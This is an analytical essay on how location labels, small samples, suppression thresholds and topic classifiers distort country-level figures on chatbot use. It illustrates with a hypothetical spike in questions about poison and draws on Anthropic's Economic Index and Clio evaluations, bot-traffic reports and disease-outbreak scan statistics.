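A billing address shows where the payer is, which may not be where the users are. If a firm in Dublin buys accounts for staff in twelve countries, all of their requests count as Irish. Registration details may be out of date or invented, and someone who opens fake accounts in bulk can pick any country. Language only partly narrows down the location, since about twenty countries have Spanish as an official language and people all over the world write to chatbots in English.

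Aubakirova and colleagues used billing location in their study of OpenRouter because they considered location data from network addresses "typically imprecise or anonymized". Billing location also doesn't change when a customer switches on a VPN. But they acknowledge that some users pay through third parties or share an organisation's account, and that a large company may combine several regions under one bill. These errors matter more for a spike in one country, which a single company attributed to the wrong country could cause, than for a comparison of continents over a year.

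Resale can mislead an analyst who uses either method. Suppose a reseller in the small country has customers in a neighbouring state where the AI company offers no service. In one week these customers ask 100 questions about poison, all of which come from the reseller's network address and go on the reseller's bill. The small country's count rises from 20 to 120, while the neighbour's stays at zero.

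### Claude's map of the world

Anthropic left location out of Clio in 2024 but began publishing it within a year. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* of September 2025 (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) included figures for more than 150 countries and every US state. The January edition kept the country and region breakdowns (Anthropic, 2026).

For the 2025 figures, the company took a million Claude.ai conversations from one week in August and assigned each to a place by its network address. It left out conversations from VPNs, hosting services such as cloud data centres, and anycast addresses, which machines in several places share. It also withheld figures for countries below its aggregation threshold.

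Removing known VPN traffic makes the remaining locations more reliable, but it also removes the people who use VPNs. If a government blocked Claude and half the country's users switched to VPNs, the published figures would show use falling by half even if nobody had stopped using it. Anthropic also depends on its location provider to recognise these services. A proxy that passes traffic through ordinary home connections is much harder to spot than one in a data centre.

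Utah is an example of what can remain after this filtering. Relative to its working-age population, it had the second-highest use of Claude in the United States, behind the District of Columbia and well ahead of California. Appel and colleagues investigated and found that "a notable fraction" of the activity was possibly linked to coordinated abuse. In an unusually large share of Utah's conversations, people or programs also handed Claude a complete task with little discussion.

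The team concluded from further checks that this activity wasn't driving its results. It didn't publish the size of the fraction, but the sample contained about 8,300 conversations from Utah, and removing roughly 3,600 of them would bring the state down to California's level. So Utah's use could be well above average even without the suspicious traffic. But the network addresses don't establish that the senders of that traffic were in Utah.

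Requests for help with basic numerical tasks were 3.7 times as common in California as in the country as a whole. Appel and colleagues suggest this may reflect tests of the model or abuse, but a reader who took the figure at face value might have seen it as a sign that California's schools were teaching arithmetic poorly.

### The visitors from Lanzhou

Many website owners faced a much larger version of this problem from the autumn of 2025, when visits surged from Lanzhou, a city in north-west China, and from Singapore. According to Semafor's *Mysterious wave of bot traffic sweeps the web* (2026), the two cities accounted for a fifth of traffic to US government websites over three months.

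Between 26 October and the middle of November, Cortes Currents (2025), a small news site in British Columbia, recorded 5,635 visits from Lanzhou, which lasted one second on average, and 2,616 from Singapore, which averaged five seconds. Another 1,292 visits, lasting zero seconds, appeared to come from a place called Marshall in the United States. The 2,105 visits from Canada usually lasted more than two minutes, so the site's editor took most of them to be from people. By the end of the year, the site had counted 32,969 visits from Lanzhou.

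The length of the visits is good evidence that programs made them, and other sites had more evidence. The owner of several websites describes in Botcrawl's *Bot Traffic from China Is Spamming the Web* a single page jumping to dozens of active users and returning to normal within minutes. Advertising revenue and appearances in search results didn't change, and real readers would probably have changed at least one of them.

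The true origin is much less clear. Semafor reported in February 2026 that experts were puzzled about why the bots seemed to come from Lanzhou, and that some visits had passed through Singapore. It cited WIRED's reporting that many people suspected companies of collecting text to train AI models. That motive is plausible but doesn't identify the sender. Lanzhou is near the geographical centre of China, so the label could be a location database's default entry for the country, though this is only a guess.

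Sources also disagree about whether the visits reach the websites at all. Octiv Digital, a marketing agency, says that this traffic often doesn't appear in a website's server logs. In those cases, someone has sent false visits straight to Google Analytics, which counts visits, without loading the pages. But Cortes Currents reported that the bots sometimes overwhelmed its server, which false entries in an analytics account couldn't do. The same label may cover two kinds of traffic.

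### Bots that change country

*Getting traffic from aocr.org?*, by the startup Tin Computer, describes visits that began in late September 2026 and appeared to come from the United States through a link from a college of radiology. The visitors used a new American proxy address for each page, but Tin Computer traced them to servers in a data centre network in Shanxi, in northern China. The machines identified themselves as Windows computers but were running Linux with Chinese system fonts.

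The crawler also connected to websites in the same way as the declared crawler of ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. Only 0.08% of other traffic connected this way. The article's full title states that ByteDance is crawling readers' websites, but its findings list the operator as unproven because a customer using ByteDance's technology could have run the crawler. Tin Computer had good evidence of where the servers were, but weaker evidence of who controlled them.

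One operator can also appear to be in dozens of countries at once. CrowdSec's *The PaperPhone Cluster* (2026) reports a network of automated browsers, disguised as mobile phones, that used 75,000 addresses in 43 countries within two weeks. If each address had sent a chatbot one question about poison, an average of more than 1,700 questions per country, an analyst might have seen simultaneous rises in 43 countries and concluded that the interest was worldwide.

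Bots can also leave a country and keep working. Cloudflare's *Yandex outage* (2026) found that after strikes hit data centres belonging to Yandex, the Russian internet company, search crawling stopped but malicious bots moved to other networks. Many people had assumed that Russian bot operations had stopped. Monitoring would have shown abuse falling on the original network and surging on the new ones.

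A sudden rise in one place is a reason to look for a matching fall somewhere else. An updated location database would also produce this pattern. If the update moved a university's addresses from one country to its neighbour, the first country would lose exactly the conversations that the second gained, and the worldwide total wouldn't change.

False visits can do lasting damage to usage figures an organisation relies on. The United Nations runs the Humanitarian Data Exchange, where aid workers can download data about crises. The Centre for Humanitarian Data (2026) reports that demand on the exchange's servers sometimes reached 20 to 30 times the usual level in 2025. After strict filtering, unique page views were still four times the 2024 figure. Some of the traffic was in what the team calls a "grey zone", with no identifying details to show what had sent it or why.

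The team responded partly by filtering traffic by location. That can keep a site running, but if the site blocks a country's visitors, that country will appear to lose interest in the data. Chatbots can also hide a user's location. An aid worker in Kenya may ask a chatbot for food prices, and the chatbot may fetch them from HDX through a data centre in the United States. HDX would then record the request as American bot traffic, even though an aid worker in Kenya wanted the data.

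The Centre for Humanitarian Data has concluded that counts of unique visitors and monthly users are no longer enough. It is experimenting with tracking groups of users by what they do, such as searching for a dataset and then downloading it. A well-designed program can also search and download, but most of the one-second visitors to Cortes Currents presumably would not have done both.

### Reading Australia in a public log

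*How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* examined the 37,845 conversations that WildChat places in Australia. Only 60.7% were in English. Persian came next with 11.3%, and 3.1% were in Yoruba, a language spoken mainly in Nigeria and Benin.

The researchers interpret the 65 languages they found as a sign of multilingual Australia, where ChatGPT may help migrants deal with institutions that work in English. Some of the conversations probably were from migrants. But Persian speakers make up less than 1% of Australia's population, and the share of conversations in Persian is more than ten times what one would expect from that. A few very active Persian speakers in Australia could account for this, or people in Iran using a VPN with an Australian server. The Yoruba figure, about 1,200 conversations, might be a labelling error, because software often misidentifies the language of very short messages.

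Only 1,288 of the conversations, or 3.4%, concerned Australian matters. That doesn't mean the other 96.6% came from abroad, since Australians who want help with a spreadsheet have no reason to mention Australia. To interpret the figure, we need to know how often people who are definitely in Australia mention it. If they did so in 5% of conversations and people elsewhere in 0.1%, the real Australian share of the sample would be:

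(3.4 − 0.1) / (5 − 0.1) ≈ 0.67

About two thirds of the sample would be Australian. If people in Australia mentioned it in 10% of conversations, that share would be only one third. Both rates are invented, but researchers could measure the rate in Australia with a panel of volunteers whose location they had confirmed, and the rate elsewhere with WildChat conversations from other countries.

The change over time is even harder to interpret. Conversations the study classes as self-expression were generally below 10% of the monthly total until late 2024, then reached 34% in January 2025 and 60% in June. The researchers suggest that people may have broadened their use as they became familiar with ChatGPT. But the category includes greetings, games and role-play as well as personal reflection, and the rise came while templated traffic was flooding WildChat. The game bot that Hicke and Tomlinson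 found would fit the category well.

The study doesn't describe a filter for VPNs or repeated prompts. If a bot with an Australian address caused the rise, the 60% figure is evidence about one program rather than how Australians confide in chatbots. Searching the 2025 Australian conversations for repeated openings would test this.

Comparisons between countries have similar problems. The researchers classed 61.1% of the Australian conversations as work-related, compared with 37.3% in OpenAI's worldwide data. They also labelled samples of WildChat from other countries, which is a fairer comparison because the conversations come from the same collection. The work-related share was 40.9% for the United Kingdom and 83.8% for China. But a few heavy senders could still shift any country's percentage, and the researchers warn against treating the differences as nationally representative.

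The study is more convincing about the conversations that mention Australia. They include disputes over car warranties, questions about entrance exams for selective schools and requests for help with Australian privacy law. The text itself is evidence of place, so an error in the network address matters much less. Anyone testing how well a chatbot handles Australian rules could use these conversations as a guide to realistic questions, though they can't show how common such questions are among Australians.

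### Do the clues agree?

An analyst investigating the rise in poison questions should compare several clues for the extra 100 questions, not for the country's traffic as a whole. The table lists some invented explanations and the clues each would typically produce. All of the questions come from network addresses in the small country.

| Who is asking | Billing country | Busiest hours, local time | Details in the questions |
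|---|---|---|---|
| Residents following a murder trial | Same country | Evening | The trial and local shops |
| Local staff of a foreign chemicals firm | The firm's home country | Office hours | Local safety rules |
| A local reseller's customers, nine time zones away | Same country | Early morning | Another country's products and news |
| A fraud ring imitating residents | Same country, with stolen cards | Evening | Copied from local news |

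Conflicting clues are a reason to investigate, but they aren't proof of deception. The chemicals firm's bill goes abroad for an ordinary reason, and so does the bill of a student whose parents pay for the account from another country.

The hours of use can distinguish traffic from Mexico and Malaysia, but not from Norway and Nigeria in winter, when both countries are on the same time. Local events can identify the location more precisely. Traffic from people who are really in a country should change on that country's public holidays, and their questions about taxes should increase before its tax deadline. Anthropic's tax-day chart is therefore also a partial check on its location data.

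Agreement between clues to a user's location is strongest as evidence when their errors are independent. If a network address and a billing address each gave the wrong country in 10% of cases, and the errors were unrelated, both would be wrong in only 1%. But a reseller's customers all appear under the reseller's network and billing addresses, so both clues are wrong for any customer in another country. Two location databases may also agree because their entries come from the same registration record.

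A careful impostor can make all the clues agree by renting home internet connections in the country, using stolen local cards and working at the right hours. Agreement also wouldn't establish how many people were asking, or why, but it would make the trial a more plausible explanation. The analyst could then check whether the questions mention the trial.

Outside researchers usually can't make these comparisons because they receive only one country label per conversation. A company could help by publishing, for each country, the share of paying accounts whose network address and billing address match. If that share fell from 95% to 40% in the same week that questions about poison surged, readers would know to doubt the country label before worrying about the country itself.

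## Is the rate high, or is the sample small?

Even if every location label is correct, a country's figure may rest on very few conversations. Of the million conversations behind Anthropic's country figures for August 2025, 283 were from Malta. If 0.2% of conversations worldwide are about poisons, we would expect 0.57 such conversations from Malta. A single conversation about poisonous mushrooms would have made Malta's rate almost 1.8 times the world's, and with no conversations about poisons, its rate would have been zero.

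### What the two ratios compare

Claims that a place uses AI unusually often, or for unusual things, mostly rely on the usage index or the over-representation ratio:

usage index = place's share of all use ÷ place's share of the working-age population

over-representation ratio = topic's share of use in the place ÷ topic's share of use everywhere

Appel and colleagues calculated a usage index of 7.00 for Israel, meaning its usage was seven times what its working-age population (ages 15 to 64) would predict. Singapore's index was 4.57. Anthropic reported that people in Brazil used Claude for translation and language learning 6.4 times as much as the global average.

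Neither country's score comes from a tiny sample. Israel supplied about 10,900 conversations and Brazil about 37,000. The chart with Brazil's ratio includes only topics that make up at least 1% of requests worldwide, so given that ratio, at least 2,300 of the Brazilian conversations must have been about languages.

The global average includes Brazil's own conversations, so the ratio of 6.4 understates the difference between Brazil and the rest of the world. Brazil had 3.7% of all use, and 6.4 times 3.7% is about 24%, so nearly a quarter of the world's translation requests to Claude came from Brazil. Its translation rate was about eight times that of the rest of the world.

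The same multiplication makes California's many requests for basic numerical help look much stranger. California had 25.3% of American use and a ratio of 3.7 for these requests, so it must have produced about 94% of them nationwide, although only about 12% of working-age Americans live there. Its ratio could not have gone above 3.95, because every such request in the country would then have come from California. A place with 0.01% of all use could have a ratio as high as 10,000, and a handful of conversations could give it a ratio of 3.7.

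### Washington's commuters

The usage index divides the number of conversations that happen in a place by the number of people who live there. The District of Columbia has the highest index in the United States, 3.82, but it has more jobs than residents, and most of the people who work there live in Maryland or Virginia. When these commuters use Claude at the office, their conversations count towards the District's usage, but they aren't counted in its population.

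If commuters raised the city's working-age population by 80%, counting them would lower its index to about 2.1, the same as California's. That would overcorrect, because commuters are in the city for only part of the day. Combining the District with the two states its commuters come from gives an index of about 1.4, close to that of Massachusetts, based on the published indexes and sample sizes. This figure is too low for the capital itself, because it includes people who live far from Washington.

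Commuters therefore probably explain part of the score, but the city's mix of jobs may also explain a lot of it. In January Anthropic (2026) reported that the share of workers in computer and mathematical occupations accounts for nearly two thirds of the variation in use between states, and the District has an unusually high share of these workers. Daily data could help separate the two explanations. If commuters raise the score, Washington's share of the region's use should fall in the evenings and at weekends, while Maryland's and Virginia's should rise.

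Monaco is a more extreme case. Appel and colleagues list it among the leading countries, between Israel and Singapore, but it doesn't appear in their chart of the top twenty, which includes only countries with at least 200 conversations. Monaco has fewer than 40,000 residents, so even an index of 7 would mean no more than about 50 conversations in the sample. More people work there than live there, many of them commuters from France, so its resident population is also a doubtful denominator.

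### Why small places come first and last

Rates vary more by chance in small populations, so small groups often appear at both ends of a ranking. Kidney cancer in American counties is the classic example. The counties with the lowest death rates and those with the highest are both mostly rural and thinly populated. Someone who saw only one end of the ranking could easily credit clean air and fresh food for the low rates, or blame poor access to doctors for the high ones.

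Chance can produce this pattern even if the air and doctors are equally good everywhere. Suppose kidney cancer kills an average of 5 in 100,000 people a year in every county. A county of 1,000 people would average half a death in ten years. It has a 61% chance of having none, which puts it at the bottom of the national ranking, and a 9% chance of having two or more, which gives it at least four times the national rate. A county of a million people would average 500 deaths in the same period and would usually have between 450 and 550, which would put it near the middle of the ranking.

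The typical chance variation in a count is about the square root of the expected number. If we expect 100 conversations, a typical variation is 10, or 10%, but if we expect only one, it is 1, or 100%. The table shows this variation for a topic that makes up exactly 0.2% of conversations in every country. The ranges cover at least 95% of samples.

| Conversations sampled from the country | Expected on the topic | Range by chance | Range of the ratio |
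|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 | 0 to 3 | 0 to 3 |
| 5,000 | 10 | 4 to 17 | 0.4 to 1.7 |
| 50,000 | 100 | 81 to 120 | 0.8 to 1.2 |

In a ranking of these countries, those with 500 conversations would fill both the top and the bottom.

A minimum sample size reduces the problem. Anthropic's *Data Documentation*, which accompanies its figures for November 2025, lists minimums of 200 conversations for a country and 100 for a region within one. Anthropic applies these minimums late in processing, so anyone who downloads the raw file has to apply them separately.

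With 200 conversations, the usage index has a margin of error of about 14%, which is precise enough to distinguish Israel from India but not to rank similar countries. Malta had 283 conversations and came ninth with an index of 2.83. Its margin runs from about 2.5 to 3.2, so it could have been anywhere from seventh to thirteenth. Topic estimates are much less precise at the 200-conversation minimum. A topic with 1% of use should appear twice on average in 200 conversations, but it has a 14% chance of appearing four or more times, which would give a ratio of at least 2 by luck.

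A large sample reduces the effect of chance, but the figure can still change over time. *Claude AI Usage by Country*, a post on the programming site DEV Community, puts Israel's index for November 2025 at 4.90, down from 7.00 in August. The August sample had almost 11,000 conversations, so chance can't explain a fall of that size. The reason is unclear, but a change in coverage may have contributed, because Anthropic describes its November sample as including customers on its Max plan and doesn't mention them in describing the August one. *Australia tops Claude usage per capita, Anthropic says* (Tarre, 2026) reported that by July 2026 Australia was in first place, with more than six times its expected use.

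Small samples also create false trends, because a place that scores high partly by luck will probably score lower next time. Between August and November 2025, use became more even across American states. Anthropic fitted a model in which the gap between each state and the average shrinks by a fixed proportion every three months. In the simplest version, 77% of the gap remained after three months, but sampling noise alone can push that figure below 100%. When the company instead used August scores predicted from each state's mix of jobs, which should be unrelated to sampling luck, the figure rose to 89%. This raised the estimated time to close 90% of the gap from about two years to almost five. With data from February, Anthropic (2026) raised its overall estimate of the time until states reach roughly equal use from 2–5 years to 5–9.

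Safety staff can make the same mistake when they judge their own work. If a company picks the 20 small countries with the highest ratios for a harmful topic and tightens its safeguards there, most of the ratios will fall the following week, even if the new safeguards have no effect.

### How many spikes appear by chance

Suppose that we expect one conversation about a topic in a country's sample and find four. When conversations arrive independently at an average rate λ, the Poisson distribution gives the probability of seeing exactly k of them:

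P(k) = e^(−λ) × λᵏ / k!

With λ = 1, the probabilities of zero, one, two and three conversations are 36.8%, 36.8%, 18.4% and 6.1%. These add up to 98.1%, which leaves 1.9% for four or more.

An analyst who had chosen that country and topic beforehand, perhaps because of a police tip, would have some reason to take the result seriously. But monitoring systems usually search every combination of country and topic. With 150 countries and 400 topics, there are 60,000 combinations, or cells. If the expected count in each cell is one conversation, about 1,140 cells will have four or more by chance. Even if another 50 cells reached four because of real spikes, they would make up only about 4% of the cells with four or more.

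The simplest remedy is to wait for a new sample. Of the 1,140 false spikes, about 22 would have four or more conversations again the next week, and probably none would a third time. Waiting delays the answer by a week or two, which matters little for a study of cover letters but a great deal for a fraud ring. It also doesn't rule out a labelling error, which can recur every week.

Privacy rules remove many of these false spikes from published data. In the August 2025 figures, Appel and colleagues withheld any combination of country and task with fewer than 15 conversations or 5 accounts. A cell with an expected count of 3.75 conversations has about a 1 in 100,000 chance of reaching 15, which would be a false fourfold spike. Even if all 60,000 cells had that expected count, such a spike would appear only about once in every two sets of figures. Twofold spikes remain common. If the expected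 count were 7.5 in every cell, about 600 of the 60,000 would reach 15. Staff whose internal tools have no minimum also see the false fourfold spikes.

### Many conversations, few people

These probabilities assume that each conversation is independent, but someone who has asked about poisons once is more likely than a stranger to ask again. Survey researchers correct for this with a formula for the effective sample size:

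effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here n is the number of conversations, m is the number per user, and ρ is the correlation between two conversations from the same user. If ρ is 0, a user's conversations are no more alike than conversations from different users. If ρ is 1, a user's conversations are all the same, so together they provide only as much information as one conversation.

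If 200 conversations, Anthropic's minimum for a country, came from 20 people with ten each, and the correlation were 0.5, the formula would give an effective sample size of 200 / 5.5, or about 36. If a tenth of the 200 conversations were about health, the standard error (the typical sampling error) would be 5 percentage points instead of 2.

Repeated use distorts a count of spikes even more. If people who ask about a poison always do so in exactly four conversations, and one such person appears in the sample every four weeks on average, the mean is still one conversation a week. But the chance of four or more in a given week rises to 22%, and 60,000 cells would produce more than 13,000 false spikes.

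Appel and colleagues say that their past work found little difference between sampling conversations at random and sampling evenly across users, which is reassuring for worldwide figures. Most people in a thin sample will also appear only once. If a company samples 1% of its traffic, someone with 20 conversations that week will usually not appear, but a program with 5,000 will appear about 50 times. Repeated conversations from one source are therefore most likely to distort the rate in a small country with one busy program.

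A company can limit the problem by capping how much any one person contributes. For the survey in its June report, Anthropic (2026) used at most 20 sessions from each respondent. It also excluded people with fewer than five sessions to reduce noise, so the results left out infrequent users.

### How shrinkage can hide an outbreak

Instead of discarding small samples, an analyst can pull their ratios towards the average. This is called shrinkage. The analyst begins with a prior, a distribution that describes how much true ratios usually vary, and updates it with the observed count. For counts, a common choice is a gamma distribution with two parameters, shape and rate. If both are 5, the average ratio is 1 and most true ratios lie between about 0.3 and 2. The updated estimate is then:

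shrunk ratio = (observed + 5) / (expected + 5)

This works like adding five imaginary conversations to both numbers, so a fourfold ratio shrinks a lot when it comes from a small count and very little when it comes from a large one.

| Observed | Expected | Raw ratio | Shrunk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 4 | 1.5 |
| 40 | 10 | 4 | 3.0 |
| 400 | 100 | 4 | 3.9 |

Shrinkage gives better estimates on average because most extreme ratios from tiny samples are flukes, but it can hide the real rises that safety staff are looking for. Suppose the sixfold rise in our small country is real, and the company samples 500 conversations a week. At the usual rate of 0.2%, it expects one question about poison, but it finds six. The shrunk ratio is 11/6, or about 1.8, so an alarm set at 2 does not go off.

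If the rise continues, a second week brings the totals to 12 observed and 2 expected, for a shrunk ratio of 2.4, so shrinkage delays the alarm by a week. If the rise lasts only one week, the alarm never sounds. These delays and misses will happen mostly in small countries and rare languages, so monitoring will give the weakest protection to the people it already has the worst data on.

The results depend heavily on the choice of prior. Under a gamma distribution with shape and rate 5, the probability that a cell's true ratio exceeds 4 is about 1 in 59,000, so we would expect about one such cell among our 60,000. That may be about right for recipes and homework, but it is probably too low for abuse, where one new scam operation can multiply a local count by ten. A prior that gives extreme ratios more probability would hide fewer outbreaks but flag more flukes.

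When the company holds all the conversations, it can avoid much of this trade-off by reading more of them. If the 500 came from 10,000 that week, the company would find about 120 questions in a full count, compared with an expected 20, and the shrunk ratio would be 5. Appel and colleagues suggest stratified sampling, in which a company takes a larger fraction of conversations from small countries and states. This takes more computing power and makes privacy harder to protect, since small groups are easier to identify.

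### Choosing which spikes to pursue

An analyst who can't investigate 1,140 spikes may want to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of flagged cells that are flukes. The usual method is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. The analyst calculates the probability that each cell would reach its count or higher by chance, then ranks all 60,000 probabilities from smallest to largest. For a false discovery rate of 10%, the cell at rank i passes if its probability is at most 10% × i / 60,000. The analyst flags the last cell that passes and every cell ranked before it.

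A cell with an expected count of one conversation needs nine to pass if no other cell passes, but only seven if 100 cells pass. The same seven questions about poison can therefore count as a discovery in a week when many cells pass but not in a week when few do. Six would fall short in either week, so this method too would miss the outbreak in our small country. The method also depends on the probabilities being right, and a single user who asks four times can make a fluke look like a discovery.

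A funnel plot is easier to read. The analyst plots each cell's ratio against its expected count and draws limits showing how far chance would usually move the ratio. The limits are wide for small counts and narrow for large ones, like a funnel on its side. A country with a ratio of 3 and one expected conversation falls inside the limits, while a country with a ratio of 1.5 and 100 expected conversations falls far outside.

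Even with limits that cover 95% of chance results, as many as 3,000 of 60,000 harmless cells could fall outside. For large countries, the limits are so narrow that ordinary differences in taste put them outside, as Brazilian users' enthusiasm for translation would. To detect spikes, it is better to plot each country against its own past than against the world.

### Scanning for outbreaks

Health departments have long searched for outbreaks across many places and dates at once. Their scan statistics check groups of neighbouring places over various periods for more cases than expected. *Early Detection of Disease Outbreaks* (2005) explains that earlier versions needed an evenly spread population, a control group or other data on the people at risk. In *A Space–Time Permutation Scan Statistic for Disease Outbreak Detection*, Kulldorff, Heffernan and colleagues (2005) introduced a method that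 needs only case counts. This makes it attractive for AI usage data, because people outside the company may not know how many users a country has.

The method calculates an expected count from the totals:

expected cases = place's total over the whole period × all places' total that day ÷ grand total

The calculation works equally well with weeks. Suppose our small country had 300 questions about poison in ten weeks, and 6,000 of the world's 60,000 came this week. We would expect 30 from the country this week. If it had 120, the ratio is 4, even though 120 is six times its usual 20. The ratio is lower because the extra questions also raised the ten-week total used to calculate the expected count.

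The scan then moves a cylinder across the map. Its base covers an area and its height covers a period of time. According to *Influence of Spatial Resolution on Space-Time Disease Cluster Detection*, the scan evaluates thousands of overlapping cylinders of different sizes and scores each by how much better an outbreak explains the cases than chance does. To account for testing so many cylinders, the software compares the highest score in the real data with the highest score in each of 999 randomly generated datasets. If the real score is higher than all of them, the p-value is 1/1,000.

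Combining counts from neighbouring countries can reveal an outbreak that no single country's count would. Suppose an analyst expects one question from each of five neighbouring countries and gets four from each. No single count is remarkable, but the total is 20 where the analyst expected 5, which would happen by chance about once in three million samples. However, *BREAKING THE CODE*, an article about the method, warns that regional totals can hide very local outbreaks. Trying cylinders of many sizes helps with both problems.

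The comparison with random datasets accounts for searching many cylinders in one run, but not for running the scan repeatedly. *Evaluating and implementing temporal, spatial, and spatio-temporal methods for outbreak detection* tested the scan on a city's health data without adjusting for repeated analyses. An analyst who ran it daily and investigated every result with a p-value below 5% could expect about 18 false alarms a year. Running a separate daily scan for each of 400 topics would produce about 20 false alarms a day.

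A scan based only on case counts has particular weaknesses with AI data. If a company doubles its users in one country while use elsewhere stays level, poison questions there will double and may look like an outbreak. A rise that happens everywhere at once will not show up. *Laboratory-Based Prospective Surveillance for Community Outbreaks of Shigella spp. in Argentina*, a study of a bacterial gut infection, lists the automatic adjustment for seasons as an advantage because a normal summer increase doesn't set off an alarm. But the same adjustment would hide a new trick for defeating a chatbot's safeguards if it spread around the world in a day.

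Geography is also a poor guide to how AI use spreads. A prompt can pass from Portugal to Brazil through a shared language without reaching France. In *Maximum linkage space-time permutation scan statistics for disease outbreak detection*, Costa and Kulldorff (2014) criticise the cylindrical scan window because it ignores roads and landscape and assumes that an outbreak covers the same area throughout. They propose flexible clusters built from a network of connected places. An AI company could connect countries by language or by the apps their residents use, although allowing more connections also gives the scan more chance patterns to find.

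### When a topic appears from nothing

The minimum counts that remove false spikes can also create them. If a combination of country and task averages ten conversations a week and the minimum is 15, it will reach the minimum in about 8% of weeks and be missing from the data in the rest. Whenever it appears, its count will be at least 50% above its true average. A reader who treats the missing weeks as zeros will see a sudden spike, even though use has been steady.

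The minimum number of accounts can produce an even bigger jump. Suppose four people in the small country have 300 conversations about poison in a week. The minimum is five accounts, so the published data omit these conversations. The next week the four have another 300 and a fifth person asks one question, so the published count goes from nothing to 301.

An analyst should therefore record a missing figure as unknown, not as zero. If figures are left out only when the count is below 15, the missing count is at most 14, and an apparent jump to 16 conversations may be a rise from 14. If figures are also left out when they come from too few accounts, the missing count could be higher than 16.

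Readers can sometimes work out the hidden number. In Anthropic's data, the "not_classified" category contains conversations that the company filtered for privacy or couldn't classify. If a topic appears with 16 conversations while that category falls by 14, the topic probably grew by only two, from 14 to 16, provided little else changed. Anthropic gives a simpler example in its 2026 appendix. If 70 of 100 conversations show low frustration and 29 show medium, the one missing conversation must show high frustration.

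A real zero can mislead too. Suppose a sample of 500 conversations from one country contains none about poison. The true share could still be as high as 0.6%, three times the usual 0.2%, because at that share about 5% of samples this size would contain no such conversations. Appel and colleagues put countries with no conversations in a "minimal" group because they can't tell whether those countries have no use or only a little.

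Changing a threshold affects many topics at once. When Anthropic raises its minimums as planned, the remaining topics will look more common than before in any ranking that leaves out the dropped ones. Anyone comparing the two periods should apply the higher minimums to the older data too.

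## Does the topic label mean what it says?

Even with thousands of correctly located conversations, a country's figure can count the wrong thing. If poison questions in our small country rise from 20 to 120, the increase is in conversations that a model labelled as being about poison, and a few of those may be about the rock band Poison. Labelling errors do little harm to a search for spikes while they stay constant, because they affect this week and last week alike. They matter when they change, which can happen with the season, the mix of languages or the labelling model.

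### A test on invented conversations

Anthropic tested Clio's labels in 2024, when the tool ran on Claude 3 models. The results are dated, but the test's design is still a good guide to what a high accuracy figure leaves out.

Tamkin and colleagues wrote down 20 broad categories, such as financial planning. Claude divided each into narrower subjects and invented chats about them, varying the length, tone and language. This produced 19,476 chats whose correct category the team knew. Clio summarised and clustered the chats, then matched each cluster to one of the 20 categories. It put 94% of the chats in the right category, compared with about 5% for random guessing.

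Accuracy fell to 84% on a second set of 19,488 chats about 18 harmful subjects, such as making illegal drugs. The team blamed the drop partly on Claude's evasiveness, which also made the invented chats worse, and partly on overlapping categories. For example, a chat about a miracle cure that doctors are supposedly hiding could belong under conspiracy theories or pseudoscientific health advice.

Invented chats are an easy test because each one sticks to the subject the team asked for. The same family of models also wrote and sorted the chats, so a Georgian chat written by Claude contains only the Georgian that Claude knows. Real users change the subject, mistype words, use slang and paste in parts of spreadsheets.

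The test categories were also about equally common, which hides a problem with rare topics. Suppose 0.2% of real conversations are about poison, and a system with 20 categories labels 94% of conversations correctly and spreads its mistakes evenly over the wrong categories. Correctly labelled poison conversations would make up about 0.19% of all conversations, and other conversations mislabelled as poison would add another 0.32%. The topic would look two and a half times its real size, and more than 60% of the conversations in it would be about something else.

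In this test, Clio also had the correct categories to choose from, which it doesn't have in ordinary use. When the team let it produce its own categories for the same chats, the results were mostly sensible. But it put many book discussions under "analyze complex global issues in politics, culture, and society", so an increase in book discussions could be mistaken for political unrest. Among the harmful chats, it put most requests for help with academic cheating in a cluster about cheating, but the next largest group went into one about unethical research and falsified results. An increase in cheating requests during exam season could therefore be mistaken for an increase in scientific fraud.

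Staff also reviewed results from real traffic. They judged 96% of 200 summaries accurate and found that, on average, about 3% of the conversations in a cluster clearly didn't belong there. That is accurate enough to describe what most people use Claude for, but less reassuring for a topic that makes up 0.2% of use.

### Errors that follow the calendar

Comparing Anthropic's safety classifiers with a model's concern scores gives a better idea of errors on real traffic. The correlation was 0.71, which squares to about 0.5, so differences in concern accounted for only about half of the variation in flag rates between clusters.

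Besides Dungeons & Dragons statistics, Tamkin and colleagues found that the classifiers wrongly flagged requests for help with résumés and job applications, possibly because these contain a lot of personal information and Anthropic bans the use of Claude to target or track people. The classifiers also wrongly flagged programming questions that touched on security or networking.

When a harmless topic has a busy season, it produces more false flags. Suppose people have 20,000 conversations about résumés each month, and a classifier wrongly flags 2% of these conversations, or 400, as attempts to track someone. If résumé questions double when students graduate, the false flags will double to 800, and the count of suspected tracking will rise every summer.

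Missed conversations can also distort a trend. Besides translations of explicit text, the classifiers missed part of two clusters that looked plainly concerning. They flagged 60% of conversations in a cluster of requests for an uncensored novel with extreme sexual and violent content, but only 31% in a cluster of unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes. If the same people switched from role-play to novels, flags could almost double even if they asked for no more disturbing material than before. Claude may have refused some of the requests that the classifiers missed.

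### Three effects of language

Language can distort a label in three ways, and each needs a different remedy. The first is a mistranslation before labelling begins. In Swedish, "gift" means both "poison" and "married". A person or a good model reading a whole conversation would rarely confuse the two, but a message of three or four words gives a translator little context. If a system translates messages into English first, the classifier may never receive the original word that would have made the meaning clear.

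A classifier may also make more errors in some languages even when it reads the original text. In the 2024 test, Clio's accuracy ranged from 95.4% for English to 92.7% for Georgian. Tamkin and colleagues reasonably describe this as consistent performance, but the error rate for Georgian was still about 1.6 times that for English. Each of the 15 languages had about 1,300 chats, so the order of the languages between English and Georgian could be mostly chance.

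The results by language don't settle whether a harm classifier treats languages equally, because they measured sorting by topic and came only from the ordinary chats, not the harmful ones. The languages included Armenian and Afrikaans but not Bengali, Swahili or Yoruba. In the 1,262 Georgian chats, a false positive rate of 0.1% would produce about one false flag, and a rate of 0.3% about four. A test of that size could easily miss this threefold difference, which is large enough to make a comparison between languages unreliable.

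In the remaining case, all the translations may be correct and all the labels defensible. Suppose a translator in our small country translates 100 safety sheets for a pesticide importer. These conversations are about poison, so the count rises from 20 to 120, although nobody in the country has become more interested in poison.

Since June 2026 Anthropic has had a classifier that labels what Claude produced in a conversation, using more than 30 types of output, including translation. About 42% of conversations that produced translations were for work and 44% were personal, so an analyst can't assume that a translation was done for work. But if most of the extra poison conversations had produced translations, it would make sense to check whether they came from a translator before investigating a possible poisoning.

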